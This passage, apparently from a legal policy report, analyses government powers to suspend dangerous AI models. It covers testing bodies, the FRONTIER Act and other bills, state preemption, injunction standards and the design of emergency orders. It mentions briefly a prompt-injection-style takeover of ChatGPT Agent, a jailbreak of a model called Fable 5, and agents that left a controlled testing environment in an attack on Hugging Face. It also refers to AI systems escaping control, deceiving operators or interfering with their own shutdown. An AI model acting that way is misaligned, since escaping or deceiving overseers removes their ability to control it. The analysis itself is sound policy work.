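Such requests would be fairer if officials put each one in writing, gave their reasons, stated that the company may refuse, and set an expiry date. A company that faced retaliation for refusing could then show a judge the written request.

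### The case for testers without power

Developers have good reasons to be more open with a tester that cannot punish them. They can share unfinished models and admit weaknesses, and the tester can begin work without a subpoena or a hearing. Government testers can also use classified knowledge of how attackers operate, which a private laboratory may not have.

Testing without the power to block worked well in July 2025, when CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. CAISI found a way for an attacker to take control of the computer systems the agent was using. The attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, less time than it would have taken to draft a lawsuit.

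But this openness depends on developers trusting the tester not to pass its findings to someone who can punish them. CAISI is in the same department as BIS, and the head of BIS pointed to CAISI when Congress questioned the order against Anthropic. A developer's lawyers may now advise it to tell CAISI less. Britain's institute does not share a department with an export-control agency, so developers may find it easier to trust.

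The main objection is that a careless developer can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers opt out, if the government defines covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Testing may also make people too confident that a model is safe. Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak even though two governments had reviewed Fable 5, and the public cannot check whether the reviewers missed anything important.

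### Test results as evidence

Supporters can reply that a test result is still useful to a court or agency that can block a deployment. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the June order's benchmark provides "the scaffolding that a workable mandatory regime would need". The EU already connects evaluation and enforcement through its scientific panel's alerts to the AI Office.

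A government test report would also be better evidence than the news articles in Florida's motion against OpenAI. In a federal civil case, a judge can admit factual findings from a legally authorised official investigation unless the other side shows they are untrustworthy. As in *Starbucks*, the judge would not have to defer to the findings.

Getting the report would be the hard part. The June benchmark is classified, and the order promises developers confidentiality. A federal agency can also generally refuse to give a state court its documents or let its staff testify there. California's attorney general might therefore know that federal testers had examined an OpenAI model and still be unable to show a judge what they found.

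Congress could require testers to send a short unclassified summary to a named official within 24 hours if a model crossed a published danger threshold. The developer would get the same summary and could respond to it. The requirement might make developers less candid, but a narrow threshold would keep most of what they share confidential.

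## Bills in Congress and the limits on state power

Congress could replace export-control letters and informal requests with a legal power written for dangerous models. Two published bills would partly do this, and three senators have been negotiating another. The more detailed published bill would also override parts of state law, which the Trump administration has been trying to weaken without waiting for Congress.

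### A test without a pass mark

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and supply what the energy secretary needed, which could include weights, code and training data. A developer that refused could not legally deploy its system, and publishing the weights would count as deployment. Violators would be fined at least $1 million per day, with no maximum.

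The programme would estimate how likely a system was to escape control, deceive its operators or help a hostile state, and would give the developer a formal report. But no result would make deployment illegal, so the chief executive in the earlier example could cooperate with every test, read a report confirming that the model helps novices make pathogens, and release the model the next day.

The energy secretary might still find a way to delay a release. The bill does not define "participate" or set a deadline for finishing the tests, so an alarmed secretary could keep asking for information and argue that the developer had not yet participated. This would block the release with no standard, hearing or time limit, and the bill provides no appeal. The developer could reply that courts should narrowly interpret a law that imposes fines.

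Hawley and Blumenthal designed the programme mainly to gather evidence. The secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, and the programme would end after seven years. Its advantage over the current federal framework is that developers could not opt out.

### Licensed assessors

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a much more detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

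The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places its strictest duties on developers that, over three years, have earned more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, to examine the risks of both the models the company releases and those it uses internally.

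The assessor would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is close to the sliding scale that the Supreme Court did not adopt in *Winter*. But the benefits of a new model are also uncertain, and its developer will probably forecast them generously.

Assessors would report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the assessor would have another seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, but could not itself stop a release.

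The developer would choose and pay its assessor, so a strict one might lose business. The bill's rules on conflicts of interest are meant to prevent this, and an assessor would generally lose its licence if it had missed a serious problem. The department could also demand a fresh assessment at any time. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue an assessor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Small specialist firms may need that protection to enter the market, but it leaves a lax assessor with little to fear except losing its licence. It would be safer for the department to assign the assessors.

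ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would give whistleblowers no way to report violations. Employees, like any member of the public, could confidentially report a safety incident, but a plan to release a dangerous model is not yet an incident.

### The commerce secretary's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to find a foreseeable and material risk, present or impending, that the model will contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The harm need not be likely. The power covers development and internal use, so if the risk was large enough, the secretary could have used it against the kind of testing that led to the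 attack on Hugging Face.

An order would go through up to four stages:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The secretary must share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.
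3. The secretary may then issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it by making a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal trial court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Every order would have to state what would end it, and the secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it. If these rules had applied in June 2026, Anthropic would have known the conditions for restoring Fable 5 and could have seen the evidence. It could also have argued that the bill did not cover the jailbreak. The bill covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", and Anthropic had shown that other public models could find the same flaws. The government could have responded by citing the bill's separate exemption for public information, which does not count information that comes only from other AI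 models.

The bill's main weakness is that no court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. A provisional order can last up to 45 days. If the secretary withdrew it after 18 days, as Howard Lutnick did with the Fable 5 order, no court would decide whether the evidence had justified it. The bill makes an exception for claims that the power itself is unconstitutional, but the exception does not clearly cover a claim that the secretary used a valid power to punish a critic. A court might hear that claim anyway, because in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) the Supreme Court required very clear language before reading a statute as barring constitutional claims. Congress could fix most of the problem by letting the court review a provisional order after, say, 14 days.

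Federal officials, including the president, could not use any other means to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an export-control order based on such a risk. The rule covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so it might even apply to a request like the one about GPT-5.6. An official could try to avoid the rule by giving another reason, such as keeping technology away from China.

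Under the bill, disobeying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison. The US attorney general could also get an injunction without showing irreparable harm. The bill states this explicitly, as the Supreme Court required of Congress in *Starbucks*.

### The bills' progress

Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating the third proposal with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The proposal would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. They disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

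| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act | Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Energy secretary runs the tests, but nobody decides whether a model is safe enough | Commerce secretary | Federal government, with the extent of its power still under discussion |
| Trigger | Developer does not take part or supply information | Imminent catastrophic risk | Government judges a model unsafe |
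| Remedy | Ban on deployment and a fine of at least $1 million a day | Order suspending or restricting the model, with penalties of up to $10 million a day | Block on release |
| Appeal | None specified | Department hearing, then federal court | Federal court |
| State attorneys general | Not mentioned | Can enforce reporting and assessment duties, but not emergency orders | Draft would override state AI laws |
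| Status in September 2026 | In committee, with sponsors asking for a vote | In committee | No published text |

In mid-September, the FRONTIER Act was the most comprehensive of these proposals with a published text. In its statement on the new bill, TechNet, a group of technology executives, called the broader June proposal a "constructive starting point". LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees. No AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

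Warnings from AI company employees that month raised interest in Congress but did not lead to a quick vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled there would be no action before the November elections. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Republican senator John Kennedy, who thought passing an AI bill would be "impossible" before the elections and probably for the rest of the year. Kennedy was promoting a narrower bill requiring a "kill switch" that the companies, not the government, would control.

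### Fines, juries and stop orders

Any federal agency with power over AI models will probably want to fine developers as well as stop them, but the Constitution treats these two powers differently. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in "suits at common law", which covers the kinds of case that English courts of law, rather than courts of equity, heard in the 18th century.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused George Jarkesy, a hedge-fund manager, of misleading investors, tried him before an in-house judge and imposed a $300,000 civil penalty. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that he was entitled to a jury in federal court. Chief Justice Roberts gave most weight to the remedy, because only courts of law could make someone pay money as a punishment. The claim also closely resembled ordinary fraud, which juries had decided for centuries.

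The ruling left some room for agencies to impose fines themselves. In *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), the Court allowed fines without a jury trial for violations of workplace-safety rules that had no common-law equivalent. Roberts distinguished that case without overruling it. An AI regulator could argue that a duty to publish a risk assessment also has no common-law equivalent, while a developer accused of lying in the assessment would compare its case to Jarkesy's.

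Appeals courts soon disagreed about how broadly *Jarkesy* applies. In April 2025, one threw out a $57 million fine that the Federal Communications Commission had imposed on AT&T for mishandling customers' location data. Two months later, another upheld a $47 million fine on Verizon for similar conduct, reasoning that Verizon could have had a jury trial if it had refused to pay and waited for the government to sue. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear the dispute. The FRONTIER Act would avoid the problem by requiring the government to sue to collect any penalty. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not specify who would impose its fines, so the Department of Energy would be unwise to try to impose them itself.

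An order to stop is different because injunctions came from courts of equity, which sat without juries. The SEC had also ordered Jarkesy to stop breaking the law, but the Supreme Court based its decision on the penalty. So an agency can probably halt a model without a jury, though it must still respect due process. If the government sues for a penalty and an injunction together, the jury decides the facts common to both, as the Court explained in *Tull v. United States* (1987). That could delay a permanent injunction, but a judge could grant a preliminary one first.

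Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer sued by the government for disobeying a final order could not dispute the order's validity. The jury would decide whether the company had kept the model running, not whether the model was dangerous. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted a similar limit on challenges to wartime price controls, partly because sellers had another way to challenge the rules. A developer that disobeyed a provisional order would have no other court in which to challenge it, so the 45-day gap could leave the penalties open to constitutional challenge too.

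### State powers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a time limit on preemption in the June draft, but the July bill has none.

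States could still enforce laws protecting minors and general laws that do not target AI developers, so the lawsuits against OpenAI in Florida and California could probably continue. California's attorney general could no longer use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce the duties in SB 53. If a judge ordered OpenAI to report each escape to the state, the company might object that incident reporting is one of the forbidden subjects. The state could answer that the order enforced the general law of nuisance.

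On a literal reading, the bill would not stop a state from banning the release of dangerous models. Such a ban requires no disclosure, audit or incident report, so a new version of SB 1047 could keep its central rule but lose most of the duties around it. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, explains that the preemption matches the functions the federal law would take over. A developer could still argue that a state ban conflicted with the commerce secretary's power to decide which models are too dangerous.

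State attorneys general could sign up to receive some federal reports and could sue over breaches of the reporting and assessment duties, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. If the US attorney general sued over the same breach, the state's case would have to wait. A state could also ask a court to make a developer comply with its own published framework, which might stop a release if the framework forbade it. It could seek an order against a developer that operated a model without filing its annual disclosure statement, but it could not ask a court to enforce an emergency order, even one over a risk of mass deaths.

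### The campaign against state AI laws

In November 2025, Trump declared that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). His executive order that December told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and put conditions on some broadband funding for the states that had them. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the policy depended on lawsuits, funding conditions and Congress.

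The first lawsuit the administration joined was *xAI v. Weiser*. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over a 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, housing, credit and insurance. The company and the Justice Department argued that the law violated the First Amendment by making developers build a "state-enforced orthodoxy" into their products.

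On 27 April 2026, a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement of Colorado's AI bias law at the request of all three parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado could not investigate or punish violations that occurred before the court ruled on a preliminary injunction or within 14 days after the ruling. The pause had no fixed end, because xAI did not have to file its new request for an injunction until 28 days after the state issued final regulations or replaced the law.

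No judge had found the law unconstitutional, and xAI did not have to pass the four-part test for an injunction. Weiser had little reason to defend the law, because Governor Jared Polis wanted to rewrite it and legislators were negotiating a replacement. Brianna Titone, one of the law's sponsors, predicted that legislators would pass the replacement before the law took effect on 30 June. The case is therefore weak evidence that federal pressure alone can make a state give way.

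The free-speech argument could threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act because they require developers to publish information. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. The argument would do less damage to a lawsuit to stop a dangerous model, which does not depend on forcing the developer to speak.

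### One decision-maker or fifty

The best argument for a single federal decision-maker is that a model is usually the same product in every state. A federal official can see classified evidence, hire scarce experts once and issue an order covering the whole country. Leaving the decision to fifty state officials also makes a mistaken order more likely. If each official had an independent 2% chance of winning an unjustified order against a safe model, the chance of at least one such order would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The real figure would be lower because attorneys general read the same evidence and often act together. Many orders would also affect only one state's users.

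LawAI, a legal research group, supported a federal framework after the Fable 5 dispute but wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers than those in the June draft.

The case for preserving state power is that a single federal decision-maker may do nothing. The FRONTIER Act would make an assessor report an imminent catastrophe within 72 hours, but it would not require the commerce secretary to respond. A secretary might be too close to a developer, or might serve a president who thinks the danger is a hoax. State attorneys general can act without federal permission, but they need a judge's agreement before they can stop a deployment. This gives the developer some protection if an attorney general is mistaken or politically motivated.

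In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, 36 attorneys general from both parties, including those of California and New York, urged Congress to reject a moratorium on such laws. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, which sent their letter, they argued that broad preemption would keep states from responding quickly to new risks. Their examples included scams, deepfakes and harmful conversations with children. States have a strong record on such harms, but dealing with those examples doesn't require an official to judge whether a model could help make a pathogen.

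Congress could give the emergency power to one federal official and still let the states press that official to use it. A state attorney general could send evidence of an imminent catastrophe to the commerce secretary, who would have 72 hours to issue an order or explain in writing why not. If the secretary refused, the state could ask the federal court in Washington to review the decision. Congress would have to explicitly authorize that review, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should normally not review an agency's refusal to act.

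## The ten cases compared

In three of the ten cases, an official's order took an AI system out of service. California's motor vehicle regulator stopped Cruise's cars, Italy's privacy authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT, and the US commerce secretary forced Anthropic's two best models offline. These officials could act without going to a judge first, but the attorneys general of Florida and California need a court order, and neither appears to have won one yet.

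| Case | Who acts | On what finding | Under what standard | How fast | With what hearing | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Attorney general, through a judge | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | State will probably win; harm to the public then presumed to outweigh the developer's | Possibly one day | Before, except in an emergency | Court lifts or changes it |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Attorney general, through a judge | Unfair or deceptive trade | Substantial likelihood of winning; irreparable harm usually presumed | Motion 119 days after the lawsuit | Before | Appeal, or a request to dissolve it |
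| California v. OpenAI | Attorney general, through a judge | Public nuisance or unfair business practice | Same as SB 1047 | Lawsuit nearly four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack | Before | Court lifts or changes it |
| Character.AI | The company, under pressure from lawsuits | None | None | 13 months after the first lawsuit | None | Company can reverse it at any time |
| Cruise | Department of Motor Vehicles | Unsafe cars or misrepresentation | Department's own judgment | 22 days after the collision | After, within 21 days of a request for the main permit | Company satisfies the department |
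| Italy | Data protection authority | Breach of privacy law | Authority's own finding | Ten days after ChatGPT's data breach | Mostly after, with the authority itself | OpenAI met set conditions; DeepSeek's ban has no end date |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Harm need not be likely | No order so far | Normally before; after in an emergency | Court annuls it, or the Commission lifts it |
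| Export controls | Commerce secretary | Risk to national security | "Unacceptable risk" | One day after Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury | Phone calls only | Secretary withdrew it after 18 days |
| Government testing | Nobody; testers only advise | None needed | None | OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 by 12 days on request | None | Officials drop the request |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and material risk | As soon as the developer receives the order | Notice first if there is time; hearing on request | Secretary lifts it, a court sets it aside, or it expires |

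### Where the time goes

The agencies were faster, but judges caused little of the delay in the lawsuits. Florida's attorney general waited 119 days before asking for a temporary injunction, and California's apparently has not asked for one. By contrast, the woman who wanted an alleged stalker kept out of ChatGPT got a much narrower order four days after suing.

In the slower cases, officials spent most of the time finding out what had happened and deciding what to ask for. Agencies have this problem too. The DMV took 22 days to act after the Cruise collision, and it did not have the full video for the first 11.

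Speed and procedure therefore conflict mainly before an order takes effect. Once the model is offline, a prompt hearing exposes nobody to it. Italy's authority met OpenAI six days after issuing its order. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave Anthropic no independent hearing in 18 days, and omitting one did not take the model offline any sooner.

Most harmful AI systems keep running. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them, or about 80%. In the other 241, the stop came from:

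- a private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product, in 76 cases;
- an agency or other executive official in 58;
- a court in 41;
- an infrastructure provider, such as a cloud company, in 34;
- a technical cutoff inside the system in 32.

The database probably exaggerates the failure rate, because people are less likely to report a harm that someone quietly prevented. Even so, the count suggests that agencies stop AI systems somewhat more often than courts do, and companies more often than either.

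### Expertise and independence

The people who know a model best usually work for the company that profits from it. A judge is the most independent decision-maker in the ten cases but knows the least about AI. Agencies are in between on both counts. The DMV understood driverless cars but had approved Cruise's. The National Security Agency could assess the Fable 5 jailbreak but belonged to a government that was already fighting Anthropic in court.

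Perez points out that older industries also depend on manufacturers for information but have ways of checking it. Airlines employ their own engineers and collect their own flight data, and independent investigators examine crashes. A hospital that uses a frontier model cannot check it in these ways, though its staff may be the first to see it fail. If an organisation using a high-risk AI system had credible evidence of danger, Perez would require EU authorities to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. A hospital's warning would deserve more trust than a competitor's, since the hospital would presumably prefer to keep using a system it had paid for.

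The expert and the independent reviewer can be different people. An agency with good testers can make the finding and issue the order, and a judge can then check whether the evidence supports it.

### Borrowed powers

Five of the ten cases relied on laws developed for other problems: consumer protection, public nuisance, product liability, privacy and export control. Officials had few alternatives. Perez surveyed 40 AI laws, standards and company policies and found a binding requirement to stop something, or to be able to stop it, in only seven. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act was the only such provision that applied to general-purpose models.

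An official who uses a power created for another purpose has to prove something other than the danger, such as deceptive trade in Florida. A developer can also correct the violation without removing the danger, as OpenAI could have done in Italy.

A law written for dangerous models makes the danger itself the legal question, but its trigger can still be vague. The AI Act's "necessary and appropriate" and the FRONTIER Act's "imminent catastrophic risk" both leave officials to decide how much evidence is enough. The clearest trigger would be a published test with a score that bars release, but none of the ten cases has one.

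Legal power alone may not be enough to stop AI agents. In 632 of Perez's incidents, a stop would have been possible but someone lacked either the authority or the technology. Authority was missing in 80% of these incidents, but in only 14% of those involving agents, where the technology was usually missing. The 14% figure is based on just 35 incidents, at least 23 of which involved vehicles or robots rather than software, and Perez calls this breakdown exploratory. The breakdown still supports the idea in SB 1047 that developers should have to maintain a working way to shut systems down before anyone needs to order it.

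### Posner's formula

The appeals judge Richard Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, reduced the decision on a preliminary injunction to a formula. A small maker of surgical staplers had cut off its distributor, which wanted the contract to continue until trial. Posner reasoned that a judge who must decide quickly will sometimes be wrong and should risk the cheaper mistake. The judge should grant the injunction if:

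P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the chance that the plaintiff is right. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Either side can also include harm to other people.

Suppose, for illustration, that leaving a dangerous model available causes $50 million of harm a day, while withdrawing a safe one costs $10 million a day. The two sides of the formula are equal when P is 10/60, or about 17%.

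| Illustrative figures, $ million a day | P = 10% | P = 20% | P = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of refusing the order | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Expected cost of granting it | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Cheaper choice | Refuse | Grant | Grant |
| Cost of each day's delay in granting it | None | 2 | 26 |

The government should get its order if P is 20%, even though it is four times as likely to be wrong as right. But a 30-day procedure costs only $60 million in that case, compared with $780 million if P is 60%. Speed is most valuable when the evidence is strong, which is also when an official can write a convincing finding quickly.

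A hearing is valuable because it corrects mistakes. Suppose P is 20% and the order would otherwise last 90 days. A hearing on day 10 gives the right answer nine times out of ten, whether the model is safe or dangerous.

| Illustrative expected costs over 90 days, $ million | Harm from a dangerous model | Loss from withholding a safe model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order and no hearing | 900 | 0 | 900 |
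| Order at once, no hearing | 0 | 720 | 720 |
| Hearing on day 10, then an order if the government wins | 180 | 64 | 244 |
| Order at once, hearing on day 10 | 80 | 144 | 224 |

Adding a hearing to the immediate order saves about $500 million. Holding the hearing after the order instead of before it saves only another $20 million. With these figures, whether the developer gets a prompt hearing matters far more than whether it comes before or after the order. The hearing reduces the total as long as it is right more than about 56% of the time, so it doesn't have to be very reliable.

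A milder order needs less evidence. If limiting the model to vetted customers cost $2 million a day and prevented as much harm, the threshold would fall from 17% to about 4%. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) recommends a range of measures partly for this reason. Customers may come to depend on a new model, so a developer will be more willing to act as a precaution if it has options short of withdrawing the model completely.

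Posner wrote that his formula was not a new legal standard and that its factors "usually cannot be quantified". In *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, Judge Hubert Will dismissed it as dictum, a remark that does not bind later courts, and insisted that the traditional test still applied. The Supreme Court's later decision in *Winter* requires irreparable harm to be likely, so a 20% chance might not be enough in federal court. Legislators, however, are free to use Posner's reasoning when they set the standard for a new power.

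The formula counts only harm that money cannot repair afterwards. In the stapler case, the distributor's losses counted mainly because the manufacturer was insolvent and could not have paid damages. A developer probably could not pay for a catastrophe either. The distributor's $5 million bond gave the manufacturer some protection. Governments usually post no bond, so most of what a developer loses under a mistaken order is irreparable too.

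### When the formula stops helping

The example assumes harm builds up steadily, so even a late order prevents some of it, but one user with one day of access may be enough to cause a pandemic. If a million deaths count as $13 trillion of harm and 90 days off the market cost the developer $900 million, the threshold for P is about 1 in 14,000. No tester could show that the chance of disaster is that low, so officials could use the formula to ban almost any frontier model, but it would not help them choose which one to ban.

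The formula also doesn't account for some mistakes being easier to undo than others. An official who wrongly withdraws a model can restore it a week later, but nobody can undo a pandemic. This favours a short order if testers can learn something useful while it lasts. But even a short order can do harm that can't be undone, because a small developer may not survive a month without its only product, and delaying a model that speeds up medical research could lead to deaths.

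Often nobody knows P. If one expert says 5% and another says 40%, the 17% threshold lies between them and the formula could justify either decision. An official could instead compare the worst mistakes. If the true figure is 40%, leaving the model available costs $14 million a day more than stopping it. If it is 5%, stopping the model costs $7 million a day more. A short order is the safer choice in this example because it avoids the larger loss. But an official who wanted to stop the model could look for one very alarmed expert, so independent testers should provide the estimates.

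Borrowed powers also distort P, because Posner defined P as the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial. Testers may be 80% sure that a model is dangerous, but if there is only a 10% chance that offering it breaks consumer law, P is 10% and the judge should refuse the order.

### A short order that a judge must confirm

A government can combine an agency's speed with a court's independence by letting the agency act first and having its order expire unless a judge extends it. The closest precedent is a U.S. air pollution law, *42 USC 7603*. It allows the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sue to stop pollution that presents "an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health. If a lawsuit would be too slow, the EPA can issue an order itself.

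The rest of the section, which EPA (2021) reproduces, limits such an order to 60 days. If the EPA sues within that time, the order continues for 14 more days, or longer if the court allows it. Before acting, the EPA must consult state and local authorities and try to confirm that its information is accurate. An earlier version, available from CustomsMobile, gave the agency only 24 hours to sue. If it did, the order lasted another 48 hours or as long as the court allowed. Congress presumably found that a day was too short to prepare a case.

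Food law has a stricter deadline for hearing the company. The US Food and Drug Administration can detain suspect food for up to 20 days, or 30 if it needs the extra time to go to court. If the owner appeals, the agency must offer a hearing and decide within five days, or the detention ends.

Banking regulators can issue temporary orders without a hearing, and a bank then has ten days to ask a judge to set the order aside, according to the Fifth Circuit (1992), a federal appeals court. Mondaq's *Enforcement Update FDIC Loses a Round* reports that one judge ruled the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had no authority to issue such an order against Advanta Bank. It also reports that regulators rarely use these orders, partly because the burden of proof is heavy. Quick access to a judge seems to make agencies careful, though it could also make them too timid.

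An expiry date does little to limit an order if the agency can keep renewing it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten days. Between November 1973 and January 1975, it issued consecutive ten-day orders against a company called Canadian Javelin. Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 shares, challenged the orders. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sloan* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the SEC could not extend the suspension on the same facts, even if it reconsidered the case every ten days. According to Oyez's summary, the Court called an indefinite suspension "an awesome power" that needed a clear mandate from Congress. Justice William Brennan wanted the Court to acknowledge how "flagrantly abusive" the SEC had been.

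The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary renew a 90-day order by making a new finding. *Sloan* would not necessarily prevent the secretary from basing that finding on old evidence, because Congress would have authorised renewals. The bill should specify whether a renewal requires new facts.

Perez proposes a similar design for AI. An agency could order a halt to prevent serious, imminent harm, but would have to give its reasons and specify the conditions for resuming. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and affected companies could get prompt review. Perez does not specify how many days the order would last or require the agency to go to court itself.

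A third published bill in Congress provides for prompt review but sets no expiry date. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July, would let the homeland security secretary restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident, such as an AI system interfering with its own shutdown, or unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, whereas a food detention ends if the agency does not answer. The developer could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

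This bill would not help on the day before a dangerous release, because no incident would have occurred yet. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers the attack on Hugging Face. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but the bill does not define "other structured testing".

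A law for frontier models could combine the best parts of these precedents:

1. The agency gives the developer a written finding, the unclassified evidence and the conditions for lifting the order.
2. The order takes effect immediately and lasts 14 days.
3. The agency files its case in court within three days, including any classified evidence.
4. The judge hears both sides and extends the order only if good evidence supports the finding.
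5. The agency cannot issue another order on the same facts if the judge refuses or the order expires.

The judge should not have to find that a catastrophe is likely, or the problem with *Winter* would return two weeks later. If the model earned $10 million a day, a mistaken order would cost the developer $140 million before a judge ruled, whereas it could cost $450 million under the FRONTIER Act's 45 days without court review. In June 2026, this design would have given Lutnick until 26 June to persuade a judge. He let some organisations use Mythos 5 again that day.

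### Objections to the combined design

Judges may approve almost any action an agency takes against what it calls a national security threat. Two weeks gives them little time to understand a classified test, and the appeals court in Washington deferred heavily to the Pentagon over its supply-chain designation. A court-appointed expert with a security clearance would help, but Congress would need to arrange for one before an emergency.

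Officials may also replace an order to escape a ruling. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. As Perez recounts, a judge blocked this "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", and the department withdrew it and issued a second one with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed the contempt ruling because the injunction covered only the first moratorium. Agencies must therefore be banned from repeating an order, and the judge should be able to rule on an order that the agency has already withdrawn.

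The opposite danger is that an order expires before anyone has fixed the problem. In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before investigators had established the cause. It set no end date and lifted the order 20 months later, once it had specified the repairs and training required. A 14-day limit on the whole grounding would have let the planes fly again long before then. The deadline should limit how long the agency can act without a judge, and the judge should be able to extend the order until the developer has made the model safe.

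Some scholars would prefer to prevent the emergency through an approval system. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that such a system is constitutional and would require developers to make a safety case before they begin development. That would catch some dangers much earlier than a stop order, but the government would still need a fast way to suspend an approval when new evidence appeared, as California did with Cruise.

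### Copies and servers out of reach

Once copies of the AI are widely available, a stop order prevents much less harm, so the government needs much stronger evidence to justify one. In Posner's formula, Hp should include only the harm that the order would prevent. If the order prevented only a quarter of the $50 million a day, the threshold for P would rise from 17% to 44%. If it prevented a tenth, the threshold would be 67%.

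Published weights are the hardest case. A judge can order the developer to stop distributing them and hosting sites to remove them, but nobody has a list of the people who have already downloaded them. Those people can run the model on their own computers and train it further, including to remove its safeguards. The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover the developer, because it applies only to companies that offer a system through a hosted service or a similar mechanism.

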